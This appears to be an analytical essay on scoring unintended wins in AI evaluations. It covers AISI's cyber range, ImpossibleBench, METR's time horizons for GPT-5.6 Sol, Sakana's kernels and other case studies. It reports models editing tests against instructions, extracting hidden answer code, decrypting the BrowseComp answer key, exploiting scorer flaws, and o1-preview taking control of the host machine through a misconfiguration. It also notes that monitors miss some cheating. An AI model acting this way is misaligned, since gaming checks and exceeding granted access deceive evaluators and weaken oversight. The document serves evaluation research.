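Van Riper argued that Blue's concepts had to work against a real enemy, which attacks when and how it likes, as Red did when it sank the fleet. Control stopped finding out where those concepts would fail when it restored the ships and then told Red how to fight.

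In AI, the opponent may be a criminal using a model, or the model itself acting against its developer's wishes. Neither is limited to methods the evaluator thought of, so an evaluator who discards an unexpected success loses evidence about what damage is possible.

This worst-case reasoning also gives rare wins more weight. One strange success in a hundred barely moves an average score, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

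1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A system that fails four times out of five has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. This figure assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. That is true in most tests, where every run starts afresh, but on a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

### Surprises as a record of ingenuity

AI researchers were collecting unintended wins well before they had language models to test. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman and colleagues gathered first-hand accounts from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures by keeping the most successful variants and building on them. These systems had often subverted their designers' intentions, and some had exposed unknown bugs. Researchers had mostly told such stories only to one another, but Lehman and colleagues treated them as scientifically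 important and checked the facts. If a researcher fixes a bug and publishes only the next run, nobody else learns about the surprise.

In a 2020 essay, DeepMind called this behavior specification gaming and described it as the flip side of ingenuity. A system games its specification when it satisfies the literal wording of a goal without doing what its designer wanted. Eurisko illustrates the connection, because it produced both the winning fleets and the heuristic that inflated its own score. But calling a loophole ingenious doesn't settle how to score it, since someone who admires the trick may still want to know whether the system can do the task.

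### The Zero Energy evaluation

The argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where evaluators often want to measure the ability to find unplanned weaknesses. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. An evaluator who counted only the routes on a prepared list could not test for the second ability.

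Some cybersecurity tests, such as CVE-Bench, specify the attack route, but AISI built an open-ended one. Its earlier cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, contained a weak route that the designers had planted. The new range, Zero Energy, had no planted route, so there was no intended solution for a model to depart from. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit a route by themselves in a company network that security experts had reviewed.

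The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing and building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models were given only a goal, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. They had no internet access, so they could not look up help the way agents had on SWE-bench Pro.

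| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. Leaving that run out is harmless because the fault, unlike the cheating that METR excluded, was unrelated to the model's behavior.

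Repeating the test also showed that the wins were not flukes. GPT-6.2 Astra won 12 runs in a row, which a model with a 78% success rate would do only about 5% of the time, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%.

How the models won also matters, because they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

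The five hours in Constantin's headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. A typical run took three times as long. The fastest run is still relevant to a worst-case estimate, because an attacker could start a dozen runs and use whichever finished first. At the median price, 12 runs would cost about $2,000.

### How AISI treated its setup error

AISI misconfigured the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. They still had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold in the network.

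AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the 23 successful runs as evidence of a rapid advance since April, though an organizer who wanted to dismiss them all could have cited this error. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI allowed for the error by describing the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", a standard term for a test in which the attacker already has some access. AISI also plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

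The runs are therefore good evidence that the Astra models could take over this network from a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. The extra access matters less to the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol seems to have had the same access, and if so, the access was not enough to make the range easy. Sol may never have noticed it, but noticing an opening is part of the ability being tested. AISI adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so its failures don't establish that it lacked the ability.

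Other evidence suggests that the setup error was not the main reason for the difference. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges that use real systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

AISI was in an easier position than Kernan because it could identify which part of the attack the error had helped, and it had no live exercise to keep going.

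The range had other weaknesses that favored the models:

- AISI switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well on simulated computers.
- Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching for an attack or responding to one.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI thinks this could help or hinder an attacker, because a small network has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate.

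AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. This is right for a test of what the models could do, but the result does not apply to the public versions.

According to Thesis9, AISI says people should read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for networks like Zero Energy, where a larger budget, better tools or a human helper could improve on what the models did. But the results are not a floor for attacks on real companies, since an alert security team might stop an attack that succeeded in the test. AISI itself says the test does not show whether the models could avoid detection.

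AISI believes the result still supports OpenAI's rating. The second condition for "Critical" concerns new attacks on hardened targets and does not require the attacker to start outside the network or face a human defender. The main remaining doubt is whether the target was hardened enough, given the protections AISI had switched off.

### Tasks that a model can pass only by cheating

An evaluator can also make unintended wins the finding by designing tasks that nobody can pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this by changing the automated tests in two existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. It used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, whose problems are shorter and self-contained.

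Each task has two versions. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer. For example, one task's instructions imply that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds another that contradicts it, so even a program that ignored the instructions could not pass both tests in any ordinary way.

The models could read and edit the tests, as programmers often can, but were told not to change them and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. Any pass therefore meant the model had disobeyed. Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench tasks by running the original fix and an empty change against the altered tests, and removed any task that either one passed. They could not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

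Cheating was common on the larger software tasks. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, compared with only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the rates depended on what the instructions said and whether the model could hand the problem to a person:

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions, with an option to ask for human help |
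|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | A much smaller drop |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more. GPT-5, the best of their eight models on the original tasks, had one of the higher cheating rates. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7, and AISI found no consistent relationship between capability and attempted cheating in its later cybersecurity study. More capable models may have more ways to cheat, but developers can also train them to cheat less. All eight models date from 2025, so their cheating rates are no guide to those of current models.

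A high cheating rate requires both the ability to find a way around the tests and the disposition to use it. One experiment helps separate ability from disposition. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. Its ability was presumably the same throughout, since the wording made no significant difference to how well models did on the original tasks. A model can pass tasks like these only by finding a way around the tests, so the 92% rate is the better guide to what GPT-5 could do. The 1% rate describes what it tended to do under one set of instructions.

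A worst-case argument should use the highest rate that any instructions produced, because an attacker can choose the instructions. A company that uses the model for its own programming would care more about the rate under the instructions it plans to give.

ImpossibleBench also avoids the problem of detecting cheating, because a pass on an impossible task is itself evidence of it. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models review the records for cheating, the models caught 86–89% of it on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had followed a faulty test and cited compatibility with older versions of the software as the reason. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was a made-up excuse or a misunderstanding of the task. An organizer who used this kind of review to remove every unintended win from an ordinary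 benchmark would have missed many like this one.

### Trivial exploits and unrealistic faults

An unintended win can show very little skill, and a single cheating rate counts it the same as a more inventive one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model from China, did more than 79% of their successful cheating by editing the tests, which takes little ingenuity. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. When one test required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text.

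A defender of the worst-case argument can reply that a trivial exploit is still an exploit. If an attacker can get into a company's network through an unprotected entry point, the company has a serious problem, and it is worse because the attack takes no skill. This reply works well when the organizers are testing the network, or Blue's plan. It is less useful when they are testing the attacker, because a weak attacker could have got in the same way. The reply also works for coding agents in real projects, where an agent that quietly edits the tests can do harm without being clever. The finding there is about the agent's disposition and the project's lack of protection.

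The other difficulty is that a surprise may come from a fault that no real setting shares. Zhong and colleagues mention a 1998 case in which a researcher used simulated evolution to develop a method for landing aircraft. The program evolved to apply a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and turned it into zero. The simulator then recorded a perfect landing, although a real force of that size would presumably have destroyed the aircraft.

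The third step of the argument fails here. The designer had failed to imagine a weakness in how the simulator stored numbers, but a real aircraft has no such weakness. The win was therefore useful for maintaining the simulator but not for landing a plane.

A surprising win is a good reason to investigate, but how informative it is depends on what the organizers find. They can start by asking how much of the win depended on the fault. If the 1998 simulator had stored large numbers correctly, the program's perfect landing would have disappeared. The Astra models' extra access gave them a head start, but they still had to find a way through a hardened network without login details.

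## The case for reporting the result under every scoring rule

Some evaluators want to know what a model can do by honest means, and others want to know how badly things could go. They need different scores, but organizers can often provide both from the same runs. The case for publishing more than one score is strongest when nobody knows how the model would have done without a shortcut it took, because any single score then includes a guess about that. METR faced this problem in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026.

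### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks while being timed. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a failure.

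Models tend to pass less often as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that the organization fits to this pattern, which is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the model passes a task that takes a person time *t*. The time horizon is *h*, and *β* controls how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1 and *p* is one half. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

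A model with a two-hour horizon can pass some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can work for two hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current set of about 230 tasks. The shortest take a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

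### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software.

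| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The remaining data put almost no upper limit on the estimate, so the upper end of the middle interval is implausibly high, at about five and a half years of full-time work.

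METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from its tasks and attempts, which shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks and on luck. But each interval assumes one scoring rule, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on that choice. A reader who saw only the standard estimate and its interval of 5 to 40 hours would not have known that scoring the same runs another way gave more than 270 hours.

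METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

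By a rough calculation, the trend favored the lower estimates. METR first listed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its corrected estimate for that model is about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, the faster of two rates METR has used, the best model in late June would have had a horizon of about 24 hours. Reaching 270 hours would have taken four and a half doublings in those four months.

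The trend is weak evidence about any one model, though, because it can't show whether that model is an exception. The other benchmark scores are more useful. Shortcuts may have inflated those scores too, but then Sol's real ability would be lower than they suggest, and METR's conclusion would be more likely to be right.

### A worked example with 20 tasks

The problem is easier to see with success rates, which are simpler than time horizons. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks once each. It passes 6 honestly and fails 6 after honest attempts. It passes the other 8, but the evaluator flags them all for cheating.

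| Treatment of the 8 flagged runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 6 / 20 | 30% |
| Discarded | 6 / 12 | 50% |
| Counted as successes | 14 / 20 | 70% |

Let *x* be the number of flagged tasks that the model would have passed without cheating. Its honest success rate on the 20 tasks is then

(6 + *x*) / 20

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 8, the honest rate lies between 30% and 70%. The evaluator can't narrow this range using the 20 runs without assuming something about the flagged runs.

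Discarding them amounts to assuming that the model would have passed the flagged tasks at the same rate as the others. It passed 6 of the other 12, so *x* would have to be 4. This assumption is reasonable if shortcuts turned up more or less at random, perhaps because somebody had left an answer file in some test environments, but not if the model looks for shortcuts when it gets stuck. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers models from four leading companies, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. If Sol did the same, discarding its flagged runs probably makes it look better than it is.

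Counting shortcuts as failures can also understate a model's ability. A model that uses every shortcut it sees, even on easy tasks, may be able to do most of those tasks without them, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could on SWE-bench Pro.

The range in the example is 40 percentage points wide because the evaluator flagged 40% of the attempts. Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow it. With 2,000 tasks and the same proportions, luck would hardly matter, but the honest rate could still be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The evaluator needs to learn more about the flagged tasks. If it closed the shortcuts on three of them and the model then passed one and failed two, the range would shrink to between 35% and 60%.

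These limits assume that the six failures were honest attempts. If the model failed one of those tasks because it tried a shortcut that didn't work, it might have passed without the shortcut, and its honest rate could be above 70%.

### Why the longest tasks matter so much

In the example, the highest success rate is a little more than twice the lowest. Sol's highest time horizon was about 24 times its lowest. The difference comes from converting success rates into hours. Rearranging METR's curve gives

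*h* = *t* × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

Suppose all 20 tasks in the example take a person 16 hours. The horizon then depends on the success rate and the slope *β*. METR's published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of roughly 0.6. With a slope of 1, success would fall faster as tasks get longer.

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Horizon if *β* = 0.6 | Horizon if *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9 hours | 6.9 hours |
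| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 70% | 66 hours | 37 hours |

With the shallower slope, the same eight runs move the horizon from about 4 hours to 66. This is only an approximation because METR fits its curve to tasks of every length at once, but the real fit can be even more sensitive. If a model passes the longest tasks almost as often as the medium ones, the fitted slope also becomes shallower, and the curve reaches 50% far beyond the longest task. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours whose results could lower the estimate, so an estimate of 270 hours describes tasks at least nine times as long as any that Sol attempted.

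Discarding the cheating attempts makes this worse. METR had flagged every attempt Sol made on several of the long tasks, so the estimate of where the curve crosses 50% depended on the shorter tasks.

A few tasks can change a horizon a lot even without cheating. When METR left out the tasks it has made public, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspected that the drop was noise from the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, had earlier criticized the task set for having only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the leading models of 2025.

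Failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated horizon. In one test, METR scored Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but cut its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower and pushed its 50% point outward.

METR also tried other reasonable curves for Opus 4.6, and the results varied by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%. Both effects are much smaller than the 24-fold difference that the treatment of cheating made for Sol.

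Harder tests would reduce this problem, but newer models are quickly outgrowing other sets of tasks too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used 37 benchmarks to measure how Astra performs without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 had done so on only four, and the fitted curve became less suitable.

### Earlier models scored both ways

METR had already compared scoring rules for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in late 2025. METR's monitor, based on GPT-5, flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacking. Human reviewers confirmed 14, about 4% of all runs. Counting those 14 as failures instead of successes lowered the model's time horizon by about an hour, according to METR.

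The GPT-5.4 figures come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report on METR's preliminary results.

| Model | Cheating scored as failure | Cheating counted as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 45 minutes | 3 hours 48 minutes | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | More than 270 hours | About 24 or more |

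The ratio has grown as models improved. This could be because models cheat more often, or because there are too few long tasks, which would make the same amount of cheating matter more for a stronger model. It isn't possible to tell which from the published figures, because METR said Sol's cheating rate was higher than that of other public models but didn't give a number.

The comparison was most useful for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though it made the least difference there. METR wanted to know whether another six months of development could lead to a model able to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to keep itself running without human permission. A generous estimate, which counted all the cheating as success and left out seven tasks that seemed faulty, gave a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR still considered this "far from concerning". Its conclusion was the same under either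 scoring rule, so it didn't have to decide which rule was right.

For Sol, by contrast, the choice of scoring rule could have changed METR's conclusion. In the earlier report, METR had judged that even a horizon of 20 hours would be too short for the dangers it was considering. Sol's standard estimate was below 20 hours, but the other two were well above it, so METR had good reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

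### Objections to publishing several scores

One objection is that people can quote whichever number they like. A company selling Sol could quote 270 hours, and somebody who thinks AI progress is overrated could quote 11. Press coverage of Sol was better than this objection suggests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the problem in its headline, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* said the performance figures were barely usable.

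Writers can still be tempted to rely on one estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explained all three treatments but used the 11.3-hour estimate to place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR had disowned all three estimates. The 11.3-hour estimate is the most cautious, but that doesn't make it accurate enough for a ranking.

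The problem is harder to avoid on a chart with one point for each model. An evaluator can keep one standard score for comparisons and report the others beside it, or leave the model off the chart. In early September 2026, METR's running list of time horizons still had no entry for Sol. METR's policy is to publish an estimate for a public model once it has one it is confident in, although it also skips some models because it lacks the staff to test them all.

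A range from 11 to 270 hours is too wide to guide some decisions. Someone who needs to know whether Sol's horizon exceeds 50 hours, for example, can't find out from these runs. Publishing only the 11.3-hour figure would make the decision look easier without adding any evidence. The wide range also gives the evaluator a reason to rerun the flagged long tasks before spending money on more tasks of other kinds.

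Critics were already complaining about the width of METR's ordinary intervals. Early in 2026, METR (2026) said its usual error was about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, another LessWrong post, called the intervals "egregious" and said METR's chart hid them. Someone from METR replied that most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. Every model attempts the same tasks, so an unusual selection shifts their scores together, and differences between models generally remain meaningful.

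That reply is reasonable for ordinary noise but does not work for cheating. Models cheat at different rates and on different tasks, so a change of scoring rule can change one model's score a lot and leave another's unchanged. This makes it harder to compare Sol with a model that rarely cheats.

The objection about detection is the most serious of the three, because two of the scores depend on finding the cheating. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review them. In the tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, nearly half of the monitor's flags were false alarms. The same monitor caught 95% of a set of cheating examples from other models. If it did equally well on the new runs, it probably missed only about one case. But the set includes only cheating that people had already noticed, so the monitor may do much worse on kinds nobody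 has seen.

In the invented example, detection mistakes would change only the lower limit. If two of the six apparently honest passes were really undetected cheating, the lower limit would fall from 30% to 20%. If two of the eight flagged passes were really honest, it would rise to 40%. The upper limit would stay at 70% in both cases because it counts every pass, flagged or not. An evaluator with a poor detector can therefore still publish a dependable upper limit for these tasks, as long as the failures were honest attempts, but not a dependable lower limit.

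### What the cheating rate adds

Scores under each rule show how much the treatment of cheating changes the result, but they show little about how often the model cheated. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose by nearly 40% when METR counted cheating as success, although only about 4% of the runs involved it. With Sol, readers can see that the effect on the horizon was very large, but they don't know whether it came from a few long tasks or from cheating throughout the suite.

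The rate is also direct evidence of the agent's disposition, which a time horizon is not designed to measure. For a company that wants to let an agent work unsupervised, the rate may matter more than whether the time horizon is 11 hours or 71.

A cheating rate needs a clear denominator to be useful. In the invented example, the model cheated in 40% of its attempts but in 57% of its passes. The 4% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a share of all runs. METR's later review of several companies' models found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Because the 4% and 16% figures cover different kinds of runs, comparing them can't show whether cheating became more common.

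An overall average can hide where the cheating happened. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, the largest group of tasks in METR's suite. On RE-Bench it cheated in at least 30% of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate, and on one task it cheated every time. METR suggested that the RE-Bench rate was higher partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. Separate rates for each range of task lengths would be especially useful for a time horizon, since cheating on the longest tasks distorts it most.

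The rate also depends on the instructions, as it did for GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench. METR believes the prompts in its own agent software can also affect it, so an evaluator should publish the instructions with the rate.

A low cheating rate is not always good news, either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if a later model appeared to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who reports a falling rate should therefore also report how well its detector performs on cheating by that model, not only on examples from older ones.

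## Would the winning move work outside the test?

Scoring a result several ways shows how much of it came from shortcuts, but not whether those shortcuts matter outside the test. People who want to discard an unintended win tend to think it depended on an artifact of the test, while those who want to keep it expect a real opponent, or a model at work in a company, to do something similar. They disagree about whether the move, or the skill behind it, transfers. The move transfers if it would work in the situation the test represents, and the skill transfers if it would work there even without that particular opening.

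Whether a winning move would work outside the test is a separate question from whether it took skill. Suppose an agent takes over a test server by entering the factory password. That would work on any real server whose owner never changed the password, but it takes almost no skill. Red's attack in Millennium Challenge may be the opposite case. Its missiles might have failed against a better placed and better defended fleet, and the naval expert's rescoring did not settle whether they would have. But Red's skill at hiding its orders and timing its weapons did not depend on where the simulator had put the ships. Asking both questions keeps an organizer from throwing out the evidence of Red's skill or ignoring the factory password.

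### The basic economy ticket

In one scenario in τ²-bench, a common benchmark for AI agents, the model plays an airline's customer-service agent. A distressed customer wants to move a trip by two days but has a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy does not allow flight changes on those tickets, so the benchmark counts refusal as the correct response.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a test involving a customer whose cabin did not allow flight changes. The policy let every passenger change cabin and let passengers in the other cabins change flights, so Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the customer first and changing the flights afterward. The scorer marked this as a failure, so there was no win to reclassify. Anthropic instead defended the solution, calling it "insightful (and legitimate)" and presenting it as a strength. It added that in other contexts, a clever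 path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking.

Anthropic described the same behavior less favorably in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the company calls it "loophole exploitation" and notes that it lowered the model's scores.

The move would easily work outside the test because it doesn't depend on a software fault. An agent at a real airline with the same policy could take the same two steps, and the customer would get the new flights. Whether the airline would mind depends on why it forbids the change. If the rule is meant to sell more expensive tickets, a paid upgrade achieves that. The airline would have more reason to object if the agent then moved the customer back to basic economy, which the system card also mentions as an option.

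The run demonstrates the target ability if the benchmark is meant to measure how well an agent helps customers within the written rules, but not if the agent is also supposed to respect the rules' purpose. The run is evidence of modest route-finding ability, since the model only had to combine two rules it had been given.

The evidence about the model's disposition is better than usual because Anthropic looked at more than one run. The behavior appeared without instructions to look for loopholes and persisted in several versions of the model during development. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent any path to a change, the model stopped. A company that uses the model should therefore state a rule's purpose if it wants the model to follow the rule.

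### The BrowseComp answer key

BrowseComp measures how well a model can find information that is hard to locate online. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model scored higher on BrowseComp than any other model had. On one question, however, Opus 4.6 found the benchmark's answers instead of the information it was meant to find.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model began with an ordinary web search. It then suspected from the question's unusual structure that it was taking a test, and worked out which one. The benchmark's answers were encrypted, but the key was in public source code, so the model wrote a program to decrypt them. When its web tool could not read the encrypted file, it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

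Anthropic made the episode public and drew a diagram of the steps. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes it as "a misuse of the system". That seems wrong, since nobody had asked the model to do this. The effect on the score depends on how often the model did it. Each of the 1,266 questions is worth about 0.08 percentage points, so one decrypted answer would hardly change the score, but a hundred would add about eight points.

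The move wouldn't work outside the test, because someone who asks an agent to track down an obscure fact doesn't have an encrypted file containing the answer. Most of the skill would transfer, though. The model recognized where a question came from, read unfamiliar code, wrote a working program and found a way around a tool that had failed. These abilities would all be useful to both researchers and hackers. The model used a key that anyone could read, so it did no codebreaking, despite the headline.

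The answer is very weak evidence of the ability being tested. Finding a second copy of the file was itself a hard online search, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the fact it was asked to find.

The evidence about the model's disposition is harder to interpret. The model may look for an answer key only when it thinks it is being tested, which would matter mainly to evaluators. Or it may generally bypass a file's protection when the ordinary route fails, which should worry a company with confidential documents. The episode is consistent with both explanations, and only tests that the model doesn't recognize as tests could show which is right.

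### Sakana's kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one calculation on a graphics chip, the kind that runs most AI models. Sakana AI built a system in which several language models wrote kernels, a scorer checked and timed them, and the fastest correct ones became examples for the next round. In February 2025, Sakana claimed that these kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used AI library.

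*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the technology site Hackster, reports that outsiders could not verify the speedups. A Twitter user who tested the kernels helped find out why. The system had discovered a flaw in how the scorer handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

Sakana admitted this publicly, repaired the scorer and revised its report. The revised version, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gives a median speedup of 1.34 times across all 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. It still cites speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

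A study later that year also cast doubt on some of those figures. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 of the tasks and examined the tasks themselves. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 without the flawed tasks. They did not rerun the original system, so this doesn't show what the February result should have been.

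The flaws differ in what they would mean for somebody who used the kernels:

- A kernel that passes because the scorer fails to check its answer may not do the calculation at all. It is useless in a real program.
- One task ended in steps that made the result the same for every input. It applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, to lists containing a single number *x*. The answer is always *e*^*x* / *e*^*x* = 1. A kernel with this constant written in ran about 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its answer was right, but real programs rarely need such a pointless calculation.
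- Another task multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The quick way is to multiply each row by one number, but the PyTorch code in the benchmark did not do this. The kernel was about 51 times faster. It would work in a real program, though a programmer could get much of the same gain by rewriting the PyTorch code.

Sakana had still cited the last of these speedups in its revised report. A few extreme cases can also badly distort an average. The kernels with speedups of 51 and 124 would together add almost 0.9 to an average over 200 tasks.

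*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists another common shortcut, in which a model calls PyTorch's existing operations instead of writing a kernel. This also works outside the test, where programmers do it every day, but it doesn't show that the model can write kernels.

Sakana's approach did have some of the target ability. On a new benchmark built to avoid these faults, the newer system produced kernels up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch. But the evidence of route-finding ability is weaker than it looks. The original system generated more than 30,000 kernels, or about 120 for each task, and favored whatever scored well. With that many tries, it could have found the memory flaw by accident, much as Eurisko found its unhittable ship. The result is also weak evidence about any one model's disposition, because several models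 contributed and the selection process rewarded shortcuts.

### The broken security challenge

An older case looks like both an impressive feat and a simple mistake by the organizers. In September 2024, OpenAI tested o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on puzzles from hacking competitions. One puzzle required the model to break into a program on another simulated computer and recover a secret string, but a bug kept that computer from ever starting.

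According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the model could not connect, so it looked around the test network and discovered that a misconfiguration let it control the machine running the puzzles. It found the broken computer and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the computer with an instruction to reveal the string. This version of the model had not yet completed its safety training.

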